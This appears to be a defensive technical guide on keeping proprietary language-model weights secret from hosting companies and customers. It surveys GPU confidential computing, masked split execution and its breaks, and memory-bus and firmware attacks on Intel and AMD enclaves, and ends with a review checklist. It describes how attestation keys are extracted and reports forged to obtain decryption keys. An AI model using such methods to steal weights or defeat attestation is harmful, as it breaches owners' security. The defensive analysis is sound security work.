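NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange within one protected group over NVLink, the company's fast connection between GPUs. The largest such group that Jain and colleagues identify is a single rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. The running example's 2 TB would take up only about 28 GB on each of the rack's 72 GPUs, so it fits with plenty of room.

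Confidential computing does not encrypt traffic between racks, which travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Weights may cross this network when one server loads its share of the model from another, and activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) cross it while the model runs. The developer has to set up a secure channel for both. Every server also needs confidential hardware, because the host can read any part of the model that runs on a server without it.

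#### The slowdown

Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4–8% drop in throughput on H100 GPUs. Jain and colleagues cite the Chrapek paper and another for a latency overhead of roughly 10–20%. Both figures can be right, because throughput is the number of tokens the machine produces per second for all users, while latency is how long one user waits.

The weights cross the PCIe connection only at startup, so encrypting them adds little delay over months of service. But when a 2 TB model is divided among many GPUs, the GPUs exchange activations for every token, and encrypting those could cause a larger slowdown than the one measured in these tests. A developer should measure the slowdown on the full system before promising customers a particular speed.

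### What an ordinary GPU exposes

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a CPU enclave can use an ordinary GPU but cannot protect data in the GPU's memory. The hosting company could therefore bypass the enclave and copy the weights from the GPU or the PCIe connection.

Jain and colleagues describe two earlier attacks of this kind. Hermes reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording PCIe traffic, without touching the software on the machine. TunnelS copied GPU memory through a modified driver while the PCIe connection was idle, so the model kept running normally.

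#### A program that reads its neighbour's memory

Other users of the same GPU may also be a danger. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program could read all the memory of a GPU it shared with other programs. The attack used Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to some rows of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows.

A GPU keeps programs apart with page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory. These tables are stored in the same memory chips as ordinary data. Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in one of the attacking program's own page tables, which let the program edit that table. The program could then point its addresses at any part of GPU memory. Preparation took about three hours for each usable bit flip, and the attack then took less than 20 seconds.

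The team used this access to copy the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters from a running inference server. A complete copy took about 1.5 minutes. The team then spent another 15 minutes comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros, with those of known models. This identified the model's family (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma), even for fine-tuned versions. The team left turning the copied weights into a working model for future work. Knowing the family would help because it reveals the architecture.

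Lin and colleagues also recovered cryptographic keys from GPU memory in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed there for less than a millisecond. Decrypting the weights on an unprotected GPU to speed up startup would expose the data key as well.

The attack has several conditions, which limit what it says about the running example:

- The attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim. A developer that rents whole GPUs has no such neighbour.
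- The GPU was an RTX A6000, a workstation model with GDDR6 memory. Nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the HBM memory of large server GPUs, though NVIDIA has warned that several generations of its GPUs may be affected.
- Error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs flipped bits, was off. The team found two cloud providers that rent out such GPUs with ECC off by default.
- Confidential computing was not part of the test. The paper lists its effect on the attack as unknown.

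A developer who has to use an ordinary GPU should at least refuse to share it and turn on ECC. On GPUs with GDDR memory, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and slows the GPU by up to 10%. It makes the attack harder but may not rule it out, since attacks on CPU memory have flipped more bits at once than ECC could handle.

Lin and colleagues also found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values from the GPU without checking them, and this result may matter more for enclaves. They exploited one of these errors to take full control of an ordinary host from the compromised GPU. In a confidential virtual machine, the driver runs inside the enclave, so a hostile GPU might be able to use the same kind of error to break into the enclave and take the data key. The driver should treat values from an unattested GPU as hostile input, like any other reply from the host.

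#### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM to make stolen copies of GPU memory less useful. They consider three attackers: another customer's machine in the same data centre, a person who attaches a recording device to the PCIe connection, and another customer's GPU that shares the same links. That GPU might read a neighbouring GPU's memory directly, without running any code on the victim's machine. The paper describes this attack but does not demonstrate it.

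The software that serves a model normally puts its weights in long, continuous stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them. A thief can therefore work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across physical memory in 2 MB pages. It also fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data through it.

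The team tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they could reassemble up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not reassemble even 64 MB in that time. CloakLM did not measurably slow the model in normal use. The team emulated the PCIe attack in software and tested it on a small image classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

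These results probably overstate the protection. The simulated thief reassembled the model by trying different orders of the pieces until one gave a known correct answer. A better-informed thief could also use the contents of the pieces, since each 2 MB page still holds about a million weights in their original order. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief could match each page to the most similar page of the public model. Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GPUs store the page tables, which record where every page belongs, in GPU memory, so a full copy of that memory may include them. Jain and colleagues accept that an attacker who can read this mapping defeats the scheme.

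With the dummy traffic, copying 48 GB took over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. That delay would hardly deter anyone stealing a valuable model.

CloakLM also depends on the serving machine having a trustworthy operating system, hypervisor and GPU driver, so it does not defend against the hosting company in the running example. Jain and colleagues present it as an addition to confidential computing, though their description of the tests does not mention confidential computing. Combining the two could make a physical attack on a GPU's unencrypted memory somewhat more laborious. They aim to make theft harder and do not promise secrecy.

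### Split execution

Split execution avoids giving the GPU plain weights. The CPU enclave keeps the secrets and does the lighter computation, while an untrusted GPU does the matrix multiplications on disguised numbers. Disguising the numbers requires custom cryptography of an especially risky kind.

Most of these schemes rely on a simple property of matrix multiplication. If *a* is a list of activations, *W* a matrix of weights and *m* a list of random numbers (the mask), then:

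(*a* + *m*)*W* = *aW* + *mW*

The enclave can send *a* + *m* to the GPU, receive (*a* + *m*)*W*, and subtract *mW* to get *aW*. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh used this method in Slalom, a system that hides a user's data from the GPU. Slalom's GPU holds the weights in plain form, so a system that protects weights also has to disguise *W*.

Soter, published in 2022, multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number and divides the GPU's result by the same number. This is quick, but the ratios between the weights stay the same. TransLinkGuard, published in 2024 for language models on users' devices, instead shuffles the weights into a secret order.

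#### How TransLinkGuard uses the mask

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains the scheme using a layer of a Llama model. Part of the layer's calculation produces the activations *a* on the GPU, where the host can see them. The GPU must multiply them by *W*, but it holds only a shuffled version of *W*, so the enclave must put the activations into the matching order.

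If the enclave returned the same activations in a new order, the host could compare the two lists and discover how the enclave had shuffled them. It could then unshuffle the weights. The enclave therefore masks the activations before it shuffles them:

1. The enclave adds a random mask *m* to *a*, shuffles the result and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies it by the shuffled weights. The two shuffles cancel out, so the result is (*a* + *m*)*W*.
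3. The enclave subtracts *mW*, which leaves *aW*.

The shuffle hides the weights, and the mask keeps an attacker who controls the GPU from working out the shuffle. If the mask is truly random and the enclave uses it only once, the attacker learns nothing from *a* + *m*. This requires whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, because adding a random number to an ordinary decimal still reveals something about the original. A model's weights and activations are decimals, and rounding them to whole numbers can change its answers. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom to a language model in this way, none of the 100 answers it gave matched the original model's word for word, though most kept a similar meaning.

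Step 3 is the difficult one, because calculating *mW* for a new mask takes as much work as calculating *aW*, which is the work that the enclave was meant to give to the GPU. In tests by Saini and colleagues, calculating *mW* took more than 70 milliseconds per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. That adds over two seconds to the time needed for each token.

### Why masks from a fixed set fail

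There is a tempting shortcut. At startup, the enclave can choose a small number of secret vectors *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, and calculate *n*₁*W*, *n*₂*W* and so on once. For every request, it then mixes the vectors with new random coefficients:

*m* = α₁*n*₁ + α₂*n*₂ + …

*mW* = α₁(*n*₁*W*) + α₂(*n*₂*W*) + …

The enclave only has to add up results it already has. With ten secret vectors, the time per layer falls from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds. Each mask is new and the coefficients are unpredictable, so the method looks safe.

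An example with two secret vectors shows the flaw. Suppose the enclave wants to hide the activations *a* = (5, 2, 9), and its secret vectors are *n*₁ = (1, 0, 1) and *n*₂ = (0, 1, 1). Leaving out the shuffle, three requests might look like this:

| Coefficients α₁ and α₂ | Mask *m* | Sent to the GPU, *a* + *m* | Last number minus the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | (3, 4, 7) | (8, 6, 16) | 2 |
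| 10 and 1 | (10, 1, 11) | (15, 3, 20) | 2 |
| 6 and 8 | (6, 8, 14) | (11, 10, 23) | 2 |

The numbers sent to the GPU differ every time. But the last number of each mask is always the sum of the other two, so the calculation in the final column removes the mask. It gives 2 for every request, the same as for the unmasked activations (9 − 5 − 2).

Each mask is three numbers, or a point in space. The enclave makes every mask from the same two vectors, so all the masks lie on one plane. Anyone who knows the plane can find calculations whose results the mask does not affect. Two independent masks determine the plane, and the plane never changes, so everything an attacker learns from one request remains useful for the next. Reusing the vectors is the same kind of error as reusing a nonce in AES-GCM.

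A mask for LLaMA-3 8B contains 14,336 numbers. If every mask is a combination of the same ten secret vectors, the masks lie in a ten-dimensional space, which leaves 14,326 independent linear combinations of the numbers in which the mask cancels out. The shuffle changes the position of this space but doesn't make it larger. An attacker who controls what the enclave receives can therefore cancel the mask, work out how the enclave shuffled the numbers and restore the original order of the weights.

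#### Results of the attack

Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer in the following times, using a program that ran on a single processor thread:

| Model | Numbers in each mask | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

At 6.2 minutes per layer, recovering all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second, against 18 for the protected version, because the thief no longer needed the enclave.

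The attack assumes that the host controls everything outside the enclave and knows how the scheme works, as the hosting company in the running example does. It does not require a flaw in the TEE hardware. It also works on a model the developer trained from scratch, whereas earlier attacks on split execution relied on a similar public model.

However, Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of the protocol, not a product in use, though they measured the speed of the masking methods on real SGX hardware. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need a fixed set of vectors to work at the scale of large models, but they do not show that its designers specified one. The attack breaks TransLinkGuard if it uses a fixed set, but does not apply if the enclave generates an entirely new mask every time.

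Two obvious repairs failed to stop the attack. Mixing a random selection of the secret vectors for each request only made the attacker need more observations. Adding more vectors made the attack take proportionally longer, but it still succeeded every time. The enclave's memory also limits how many vectors can be added, since a TEE with 128 MB could store at most about 56 per layer for LLaMA-3 8B.

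Soter has a related problem with its defence against tampering. It mixes test inputs with real ones and checks the GPU's results on the tests. Since it builds the tests from ten fixed vectors, the host can learn to recognise them, return correct results for them and falsify the rest. This doesn't reveal the weights, but the enclave can no longer rely on the GPU's results. Saini and colleagues report that TSQP, a 2025 scheme, has the same weakness.

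### The cost of fresh masks

An enclave can avoid the attack by calculating *mW* from scratch for each new mask. Saini and colleagues measured the cost for LLaMA-3 8B:

| | Masks from a fixed set | Fresh masks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, after a prompt of 128 tokens | 3.61 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Tokens per second, with eight requests at once | 18.6 | 0.5 |

The enclave code used only one processor thread, so a better program would narrow the gap. But users would not accept a three-minute wait, and the service would still be slow even if it ran ten times faster.

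Another option is to prepare many masks in advance and use each one only once, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues do in SpliTEE. On an Intel TDX machine with an ordinary GPU, SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model in the CPU enclave, though still about eight times slower than the GPU alone. SpliTEE protects users' prompts from a provider that already has the weights, so a developer could not use it unchanged to protect a model from theft.

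TransLinkGuard would need a very large stock of masks and corrections. Each mask for a layer of LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 numbers, and the matching correction *mW* has 4,096. At 4 bytes per number, each token uses up 74 KB per layer, or 2.4 MB across the model's 32 layers. A million tokens would use up 2.4 TB, about 150 times the size of the model at 2 bytes per weight.

Calculating the corrections also takes computing power. The enclave could do it during quiet periods, but a busy service would soon use up the stock. The developer could instead calculate them on its own GPUs and send them to the enclave in encrypted form, but it would then have to do one multiplication itself for every one done on the untrusted GPU, which defeats much of the purpose of using that GPU.

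### Earlier attacks and a proposed repair

The earliest split systems ran a few sensitive layers in the enclave and left the others unprotected on the GPU, which exposed much of the model. Later designs disguised all the layers they sent to the GPU, but researchers broke one disguise after another. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team defeated schemes that add numbers to the weights, and how another attack, ArrowMatch, defeated shuffling and scaling. A newer scheme, ArrowCloak, combined several disguises.

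In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues broke ArrowCloak too, along with TransLinkGuard and three other schemes. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. The attack exploits this similarity, so it does not depend on how the enclave makes its masks. Shuffling the columns of a weight matrix, or multiplying each by a secret number, does not change the proportions within a column, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to those of the public model. The other disguises hide too little of each column to prevent this.

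The stolen copies averaged about 90% accuracy across ten combinations of model and task. A thief who had the plain weights would average 91%, and one who had only the public model and a little training data would average 63%. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. A developer who trained a model from scratch and never published a related version would be safe from this attack, but not from the one by Saini and colleagues.

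Zhou and colleagues also propose a repair, which mixes several rows and columns together so that no original column survives. Their attack on the repaired scheme did no better on average than starting from the public model. But they tested the repair only with the attack they had built for the older schemes, without adapting it, and they say they do not claim general security. The designers of the broken schemes had also shown that their disguises withstood the obvious attacks.

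The repaired scheme is also slow. In a prototype, one block of BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters, took 0.9 seconds to process 768 tokens. Most of that time went on moving data between the enclave and the GPU and removing the disguise. The full model has 12 blocks, so a single pass would take about 11 seconds.

TransLinkGuard's designers do not seem to have published a reply to either attack. Saini and colleagues offer no repaired version, but they call for new protocols that are fast without reusing secret material.

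A developer whose customers have no GPU with a TEE could instead run a smaller model entirely inside the CPU enclave, so that no weights leave it. In tests by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, a model with 4 billion parameters took about 83 seconds to generate 800 tokens inside a TDX virtual machine, or roughly ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

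## Judging the hardware's remaining weaknesses

A developer can avoid every error in the code, the encryption and the attestation checks and still have the weights stolen, because the processor has weaknesses that software inside the enclave cannot fix. Some attacks require attaching a device to the machine, so they matter most when the attacker could be a data-centre technician or a customer who runs the model in their own server room. Other attacks require only control of the host's software, which every hosting company has.

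### How TEE.fail extracts a signing key

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on current Intel and AMD servers. It exploits the way these servers encrypt memory. Data leaves the processor as ciphertext and crosses a set of wires, the memory bus, to the memory modules. The encryption uses no nonce, so the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data. Equal data at one address therefore always gives equal ciphertext:

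| Write to the same address | Data | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | C4 |
| Second | 9 | 1E |
| Third | 5 | C4 |

An observer who can't decrypt C4 still learns that the first and third values were the same. If the observer knows that the first value was 5, they also know that the third was 5.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes this as a step back from the older version of SGX for PCs, which had stronger memory protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server version supports 1 TB.

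The team used the repetition to steal the key used to authenticate an Intel machine's attestation reports. The signing software uses a secret one-time number to create each signature. It splits this number into small pieces and looks up one table entry for each piece. With 4-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number needs 64 lookups. The team recorded the ciphertext of every entry, then matched each lookup to an entry, which revealed the number piece by piece. Anyone who has the whole number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key, so the team needed to observe only one signature.

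Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for monitoring a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their device from second-hand parts costing less than $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. It could monitor only one memory channel, so they also changed the machine's operating system to place the right data on that channel and to control when the enclave ran. The attacker therefore needs control of the host as well as physical access, and a customer that owns the machine has both.

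The Intel machines had every security update, and Intel's attestation system rated them fully trusted. The team could use the stolen key to sign reports for enclaves that did not exist.

Chuang and colleagues defeated an NVIDIA GPU's attestation without breaking into the GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

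On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code was constant-time, which prevents timing leaks but doesn't prevent ciphertext from repeating. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" didn't prevent the attack either, because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop a device on the bus from reading it.

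### Other devices on the memory bus

TEE.fail is one of four such attacks disclosed within a year. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine.

| Attack | Year | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses |
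| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes |

Some of the TEE.fail researchers also developed WireTap, an attack that forges attestation reports for SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data in enclaves, and the network sent the team its secret seed. A KMS also relies on an attestation report when it decides whether to release a data key.

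Battering RAM behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory. It then makes two addresses point to the same memory cell, so an attacker can copy or replay ciphertext. According to Keysight (2025), this allowed the researchers to read and write SGX memory as plaintext and falsify SEV-SNP attestation.

DDRop exploits the lack of "freshness", meaning that the processor cannot check whether encrypted memory is current. The interposer makes a memory module ignore a write, and the processor later decrypts the old contents without an error. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used DDRop to switch a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory, and to give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. A stronger memory-integrity setting in TDX prevents the debug-mode attack but not the copied measurement.

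DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, but DDRop's interposer runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker can then do the rest from software.

### How one machine endangers a model hosted elsewhere

Suppose the 2 TB model runs in a well-guarded data centre, and a thief has copied the encrypted weights from a storage bucket. The thief buys an Intel server, attaches an interposer at home and extracts the server's attestation key. The thief then uses the key to sign a false report containing the approved measurement, and sends it to the KMS. If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel processor, it releases the data key to an unprotected machine, and the thief can decrypt the whole model without going near the data centre.

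The usual attestation checks do not stop this. The thief can set the debug flag to "off", copy in the KMS's nonce and include whatever value ties the report to the connection. The patch-level check also passes, because the server was up to date.

The thief does still need the encrypted files and a network route to the KMS, but a hosting company already has both.

An attacker may not need to forge a report. In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a Secret Network enclave without extracting the attestation key. A customer could similarly target the temporary private key that the enclave uses to receive the data key. Stealing either key is far easier than reconstructing 2 TB of weights from encrypted traffic.

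### What "out of scope" means in two buildings

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) cannot change the memory encryption, so existing chips will remain vulnerable.

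The companies sometimes address physical attacks. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed one that could let an attacker run code on the chip's security processor. AMD considered it out of scope but had already released updates as an extra layer of defence.

The exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites. An outsider would have to get past all of these, install the device on the right machine and retrieve the data. According to the essay, this would be hard to do without leaving traces or alerting a whistleblower.

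The guards offer less protection against the cloud company's own technicians, who have a reason to open machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention interposers installed during shipping and governments that compel access. All three threats are more plausible when an attack needs only one visit of a few minutes. A developer who fears the cloud company itself can't count its guards as a defence.

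When the hardware is on a customer's premises, the exclusion applies to the attacker the developer wants to stop, the customer. The customer already has the encrypted weights, and the KMS is meant to release the key to the customer's machine, so a determined customer can probably get the unencrypted weights with less than $1,000 of equipment.

### Limiting which machines can receive the key

A developer can record the identity of each permitted chip and have the KMS reject reports from any other chip, even if they otherwise appear valid. A key extracted from the thief's server is then useless, because it can sign reports only for that server. WhatsApp's Private Processing lacked this restriction when Trail of Bits audited it.

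An allow-list is easier to maintain for one model than for a messaging service, since a 2 TB model might run on only a few dozen machines. The list should also record which GPUs belong with which processor, because the TEE.fail attack succeeded with a GPU report from another computer. Whoever updates the list when a technician replaces a part becomes another insider who could approve a hostile machine.

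Cloud customers often don't know which physical machine they will get. They can ask instead for proof of location, a signed statement that the processor is in a particular company's data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the large providers:

- **Google Cloud's** TDX reports carried no Google signature at the time of the essay. Google publishes its virtual-machine firmware, so anyone could run it elsewhere and produce reports that look the same.
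- **Microsoft Azure** provides a certificate that shows a virtual machine is running in Azure, though customers cannot match Microsoft's software there to its published source code.
- **AWS** signs Nitro attestations itself, so the signature identifies both the software and the operator.

Intel has also published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would let any hosting company sign for the processors it controls. According to the essay, the tools for it are unfinished.

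Both defences work only if the permitted machines are physically secure. They stop a thief who uses a server at home, but not a technician who attaches an interposer to a permitted machine, or a customer whose own machine is permitted. Proof of location also requires trusting the company that signs it.

For machines on the list, the developer has to rely on physical controls, such as escorting technicians, sealing cases, and inspecting memory modules after delivery and every repair. At a customer's site, the developer could require its own seals and surprise inspections, but the customer would have plenty of time to tamper with the machines between visits.

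### Attacks that need only control of the host

In 2026, researchers disclosed several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that require no physical access. For most hosted models, these are a more immediate concern than physical attacks, because the attacker needs only powers that a hosting company already has. AMD designed SEV-SNP to treat the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) as untrusted, so the company can't dismiss these attacks as out of scope.

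#### Fabricked

When an AMD server starts, a security processor on the chip sets up a table that records which software may use each page of memory. The table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting an enclave's memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the BIOS to send the security processor's writes to the wrong place. This left the table unprotected, so the hypervisor could edit it.

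The team used this access to turn on debugging after a virtual machine had passed attestation. Because the debug setting is encrypted, the host could only replace its ciphertext, and each replacement had a 50% chance of turning debugging on. In 1,006 experiments, this took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine could not detect any of these attempts. In the running example, the host could use this to read the data key from the enclave's memory during startup.

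The team also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and the attack worked every time. A KMS that trusted the resulting report would send the data key to the host's program.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, published in April 2026, lists fixes for its main server processors from November and December 2025. It also lists the minimum firmware versions that a verifier should require. The KMS should enforce these versions through its patch-level check, since a hostile host might not install the update.

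#### Mior, Skyfall and StackWarp

This kind of attack remains possible after the fix for Fabricked. Mior, which became public in November 2026, also stops the security processor from setting up the table, but does so by redirecting the processor's writes to a graphics card. If the processor checks the values, the card can return the expected ones. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. The researchers tested one Zen 5 chip and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

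Skyfall uses data that remains in the processor's cache after the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. Its researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To do this, they modified the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, but they say a real attacker could reach that point by running the machine one step at a time.

| Attack | What the host must control | What it gains | Fix |
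|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reads and changes memory; forges measurements | Released for main server chips in late 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Reads and changes memory; forges measurements | Security firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Reads registers and some memory | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
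| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with simultaneous multithreading on | Runs code inside the virtual machine | Turning off simultaneous multithreading, until a hardware or microcode fix is in place |

AMD's planned dates are for delivery to server makers, which then have to release their own updates. Until an update reaches the machine, the developer has to choose between keeping the model offline and accepting the risk.

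The developer can rule out some attacks by requiring certain settings. *StackWarp*, disclosed in January 2026, depends on simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one processor core. SEV-SNP reports whether this feature is on, so a KMS can require it to be off. PowerHooK extracts parts of AES keys using the processor's own power readings. AMD points out that this attack needs an interface called RAPL, which a SEV-SNP guest can require the host to disable.

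#### Severity scores and Intel

A developer who patches only flaws with high severity scores would miss most of these. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail*, lists a score of 5.9 out of 10 for Fabricked and notes that WireTap and TEE.fail have no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's score for Fabricked counts damage to the virtual machine's integrity but no loss of confidentiality, which is the main danger for model weights. Yet Schlüter and colleagues could read all of the virtual machine's memory.

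The long list of attacks on AMD doesn't show that Intel's TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel too, but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more of its code, which makes flaws easier to find. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

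### Inferring weights from ciphertext and radio signals

A few attacks try to recover the weights themselves instead of a key. HyperTheft (2024) inferred a neural network's weights from patterns in an enclave's encrypted memory. Schlüter and colleagues list it among attacks that, like TEE.fail, rely on seeing ciphertext.

HyperTheft is far from being able to recover the 2 TB model. The weights don't change while the model runs, so an observer sees no changes in their ciphertext to compare. The attack needs values that change during the calculation, and in the running example most of those are in GPU memory rather than the CPU's encrypted memory. On newer AMD chips, ciphertext hiding also stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, though an attacker with an interposer can still read it. The attack is more realistic against a small model that runs entirely in a CPU enclave.

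In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (March 2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network by measuring the electromagnetic signals that a GPU gives off as it works. They placed a probe directly above the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. The power that a GPU uses depends slightly on the numbers it multiplies, so attackers who know the input can predict the signal for each possible weight and see which prediction best matches the measurements. *Kraken* improved on earlier attacks by modelling groups of 32 threads together and by combining several calculations that use the same weight.

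That network had roughly 10,000 weights, so the trillion-parameter model is about 100 million times larger. An attacker would also have to pick out one GPU's signal among many and know the input to every layer. The host can send its own prompts, but the inputs to later layers depend on the weights of earlier ones, so errors in the recovered weights would accumulate.

Horvath and colleagues also detected leakage from an RTX 4090 running a language model, at 100 cm and through glass. They call this part of their work exploratory. It shows that some information about the weights leaks, but this is still far from a usable copy.

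A private fine-tune of a public model would be an easier target. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains only a small set of additional weights, so a thief would have to steal only those and could download the rest. Even that small set often contains millions of numbers, hundreds of times more than the network on the Jetson.

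## Reviewing an enclave before it receives weights

A software review can find the developer's mistakes while the enclave still holds nothing worth stealing, though it can't remove the hardware's weaknesses. The reviewer needs the source code, the finished enclave image and access to the KMS. The review should use a dummy key and dummy weights on the type of machine that will run the service.

| Step | Evidence for a pass |
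|---|---|
| 1. List everything that enters and leaves the enclave | A measurement, a signature or a check in the code covers every input, and the running enclave has no inputs or outputs missing from the list |
| 2. Scan for secrets and unsafe calls | The scan finds flaws that the reviewer planted in a copy of the code, and a person has resolved every other warning |
| 3. Test with a misbehaving host | The enclave works normally with good inputs, refuses each bad one, and never outputs the dummy key |
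| 4. Rebuild the image | A second team, using its own machines, gets the same measurement from the reviewed source code |
| 5. Check the key policy | The KMS releases the dummy key only to the approved enclave, and nobody can change that rule alone |
| 6. Rehearse revocation | The KMS refuses the old image, and the team has measured how long copies already running keep their access |

Any fix to the enclave's code produces a new image, which the reviewer then has to scan, test and rebuild again.

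### Listing what crosses the boundary

For the 2 TB model, the inputs include the weights, tokenizer files, settings, device tables, the clock, user requests, and replies from the KMS. The outputs include answers, logs, metrics, and crash dumps. For each input, the reviewer records who supplies it, what protects it, and which program reads it.

The developer's design documents are a good starting point, but the running enclave may have undocumented inputs. On Linux, `/proc/ioports` lists the ports a virtual machine uses to communicate with its devices. Hess and colleagues read this file inside one of WhatsApp's virtual machines and found ports for a keyboard, a serial connection and a device that lets the host offer files to the guest. In a simulation, they used the last device to write data of their choice into the guest's memory. They recommend keeping a list of trusted devices.

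The reviewer should also check exactly what each hash covers. WhatsApp's hash for a folder of private model files covered the files' contents, in alphabetical order by file name, but not the names. An engineer could therefore rename the files without changing the hash and make the server load a model from a file that reviewers had ignored. Meta had not fixed this by the end of the audit, and argued that these files could not run code in the virtual machine.

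### What automated tools can find

A text search can find many fixed keys and suspicious print statements in minutes. Following a secret through several functions is harder. Niu and colleagues relied mainly on manual inspection because they found no mature tool for auditing TEE code systematically.

#### Following data through a trusted application

Ma, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DITING*, built an analyser for trusted applications. The program that calls a trusted application declares whether each parameter is an input, an output or shared memory. DITING reads these declarations, then uses CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis engine, to follow each parameter through the code. It applies three rules:

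- The application must encrypt data before copying it to an output.
- It must test an input in a condition before using it to copy memory, reserve memory or select an array entry.
- It must copy shared memory into the TEE before working on it.

For example, DITING should follow the caller's length to the unchecked copy in `ta_sec_key`, find no condition on the way, and report the line.

DITING's developers tested it on 110 cases, 90 with flaws and 20 without. It gave 91 warnings, 81 of them correct, so it found 90% of the flaws and 11% of its warnings were false alarms. It did worst on missing input checks, finding 23 of 29. The developers wrote both the rules and the test cases, so it may do worse on unfamiliar code. On 16 popular GitHub projects, they judged 55 of its 68 warnings correct, but the number of flaws it missed there is unknown.

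DITING defines encryption and checking loosely. It treats any function whose name contains "enc" or "cipher" as encryption, so `copy_reference` would count, and so would `decipher_weights`, which does the opposite. Almost any condition that mentions an input counts as a check, so `if (length > 0)` would satisfy the rule without preventing an overflow.

The rules also cover only data that the application returns through its parameters, so they would miss the key that *comcast_crypto_gp_ta* prints to its debug log.

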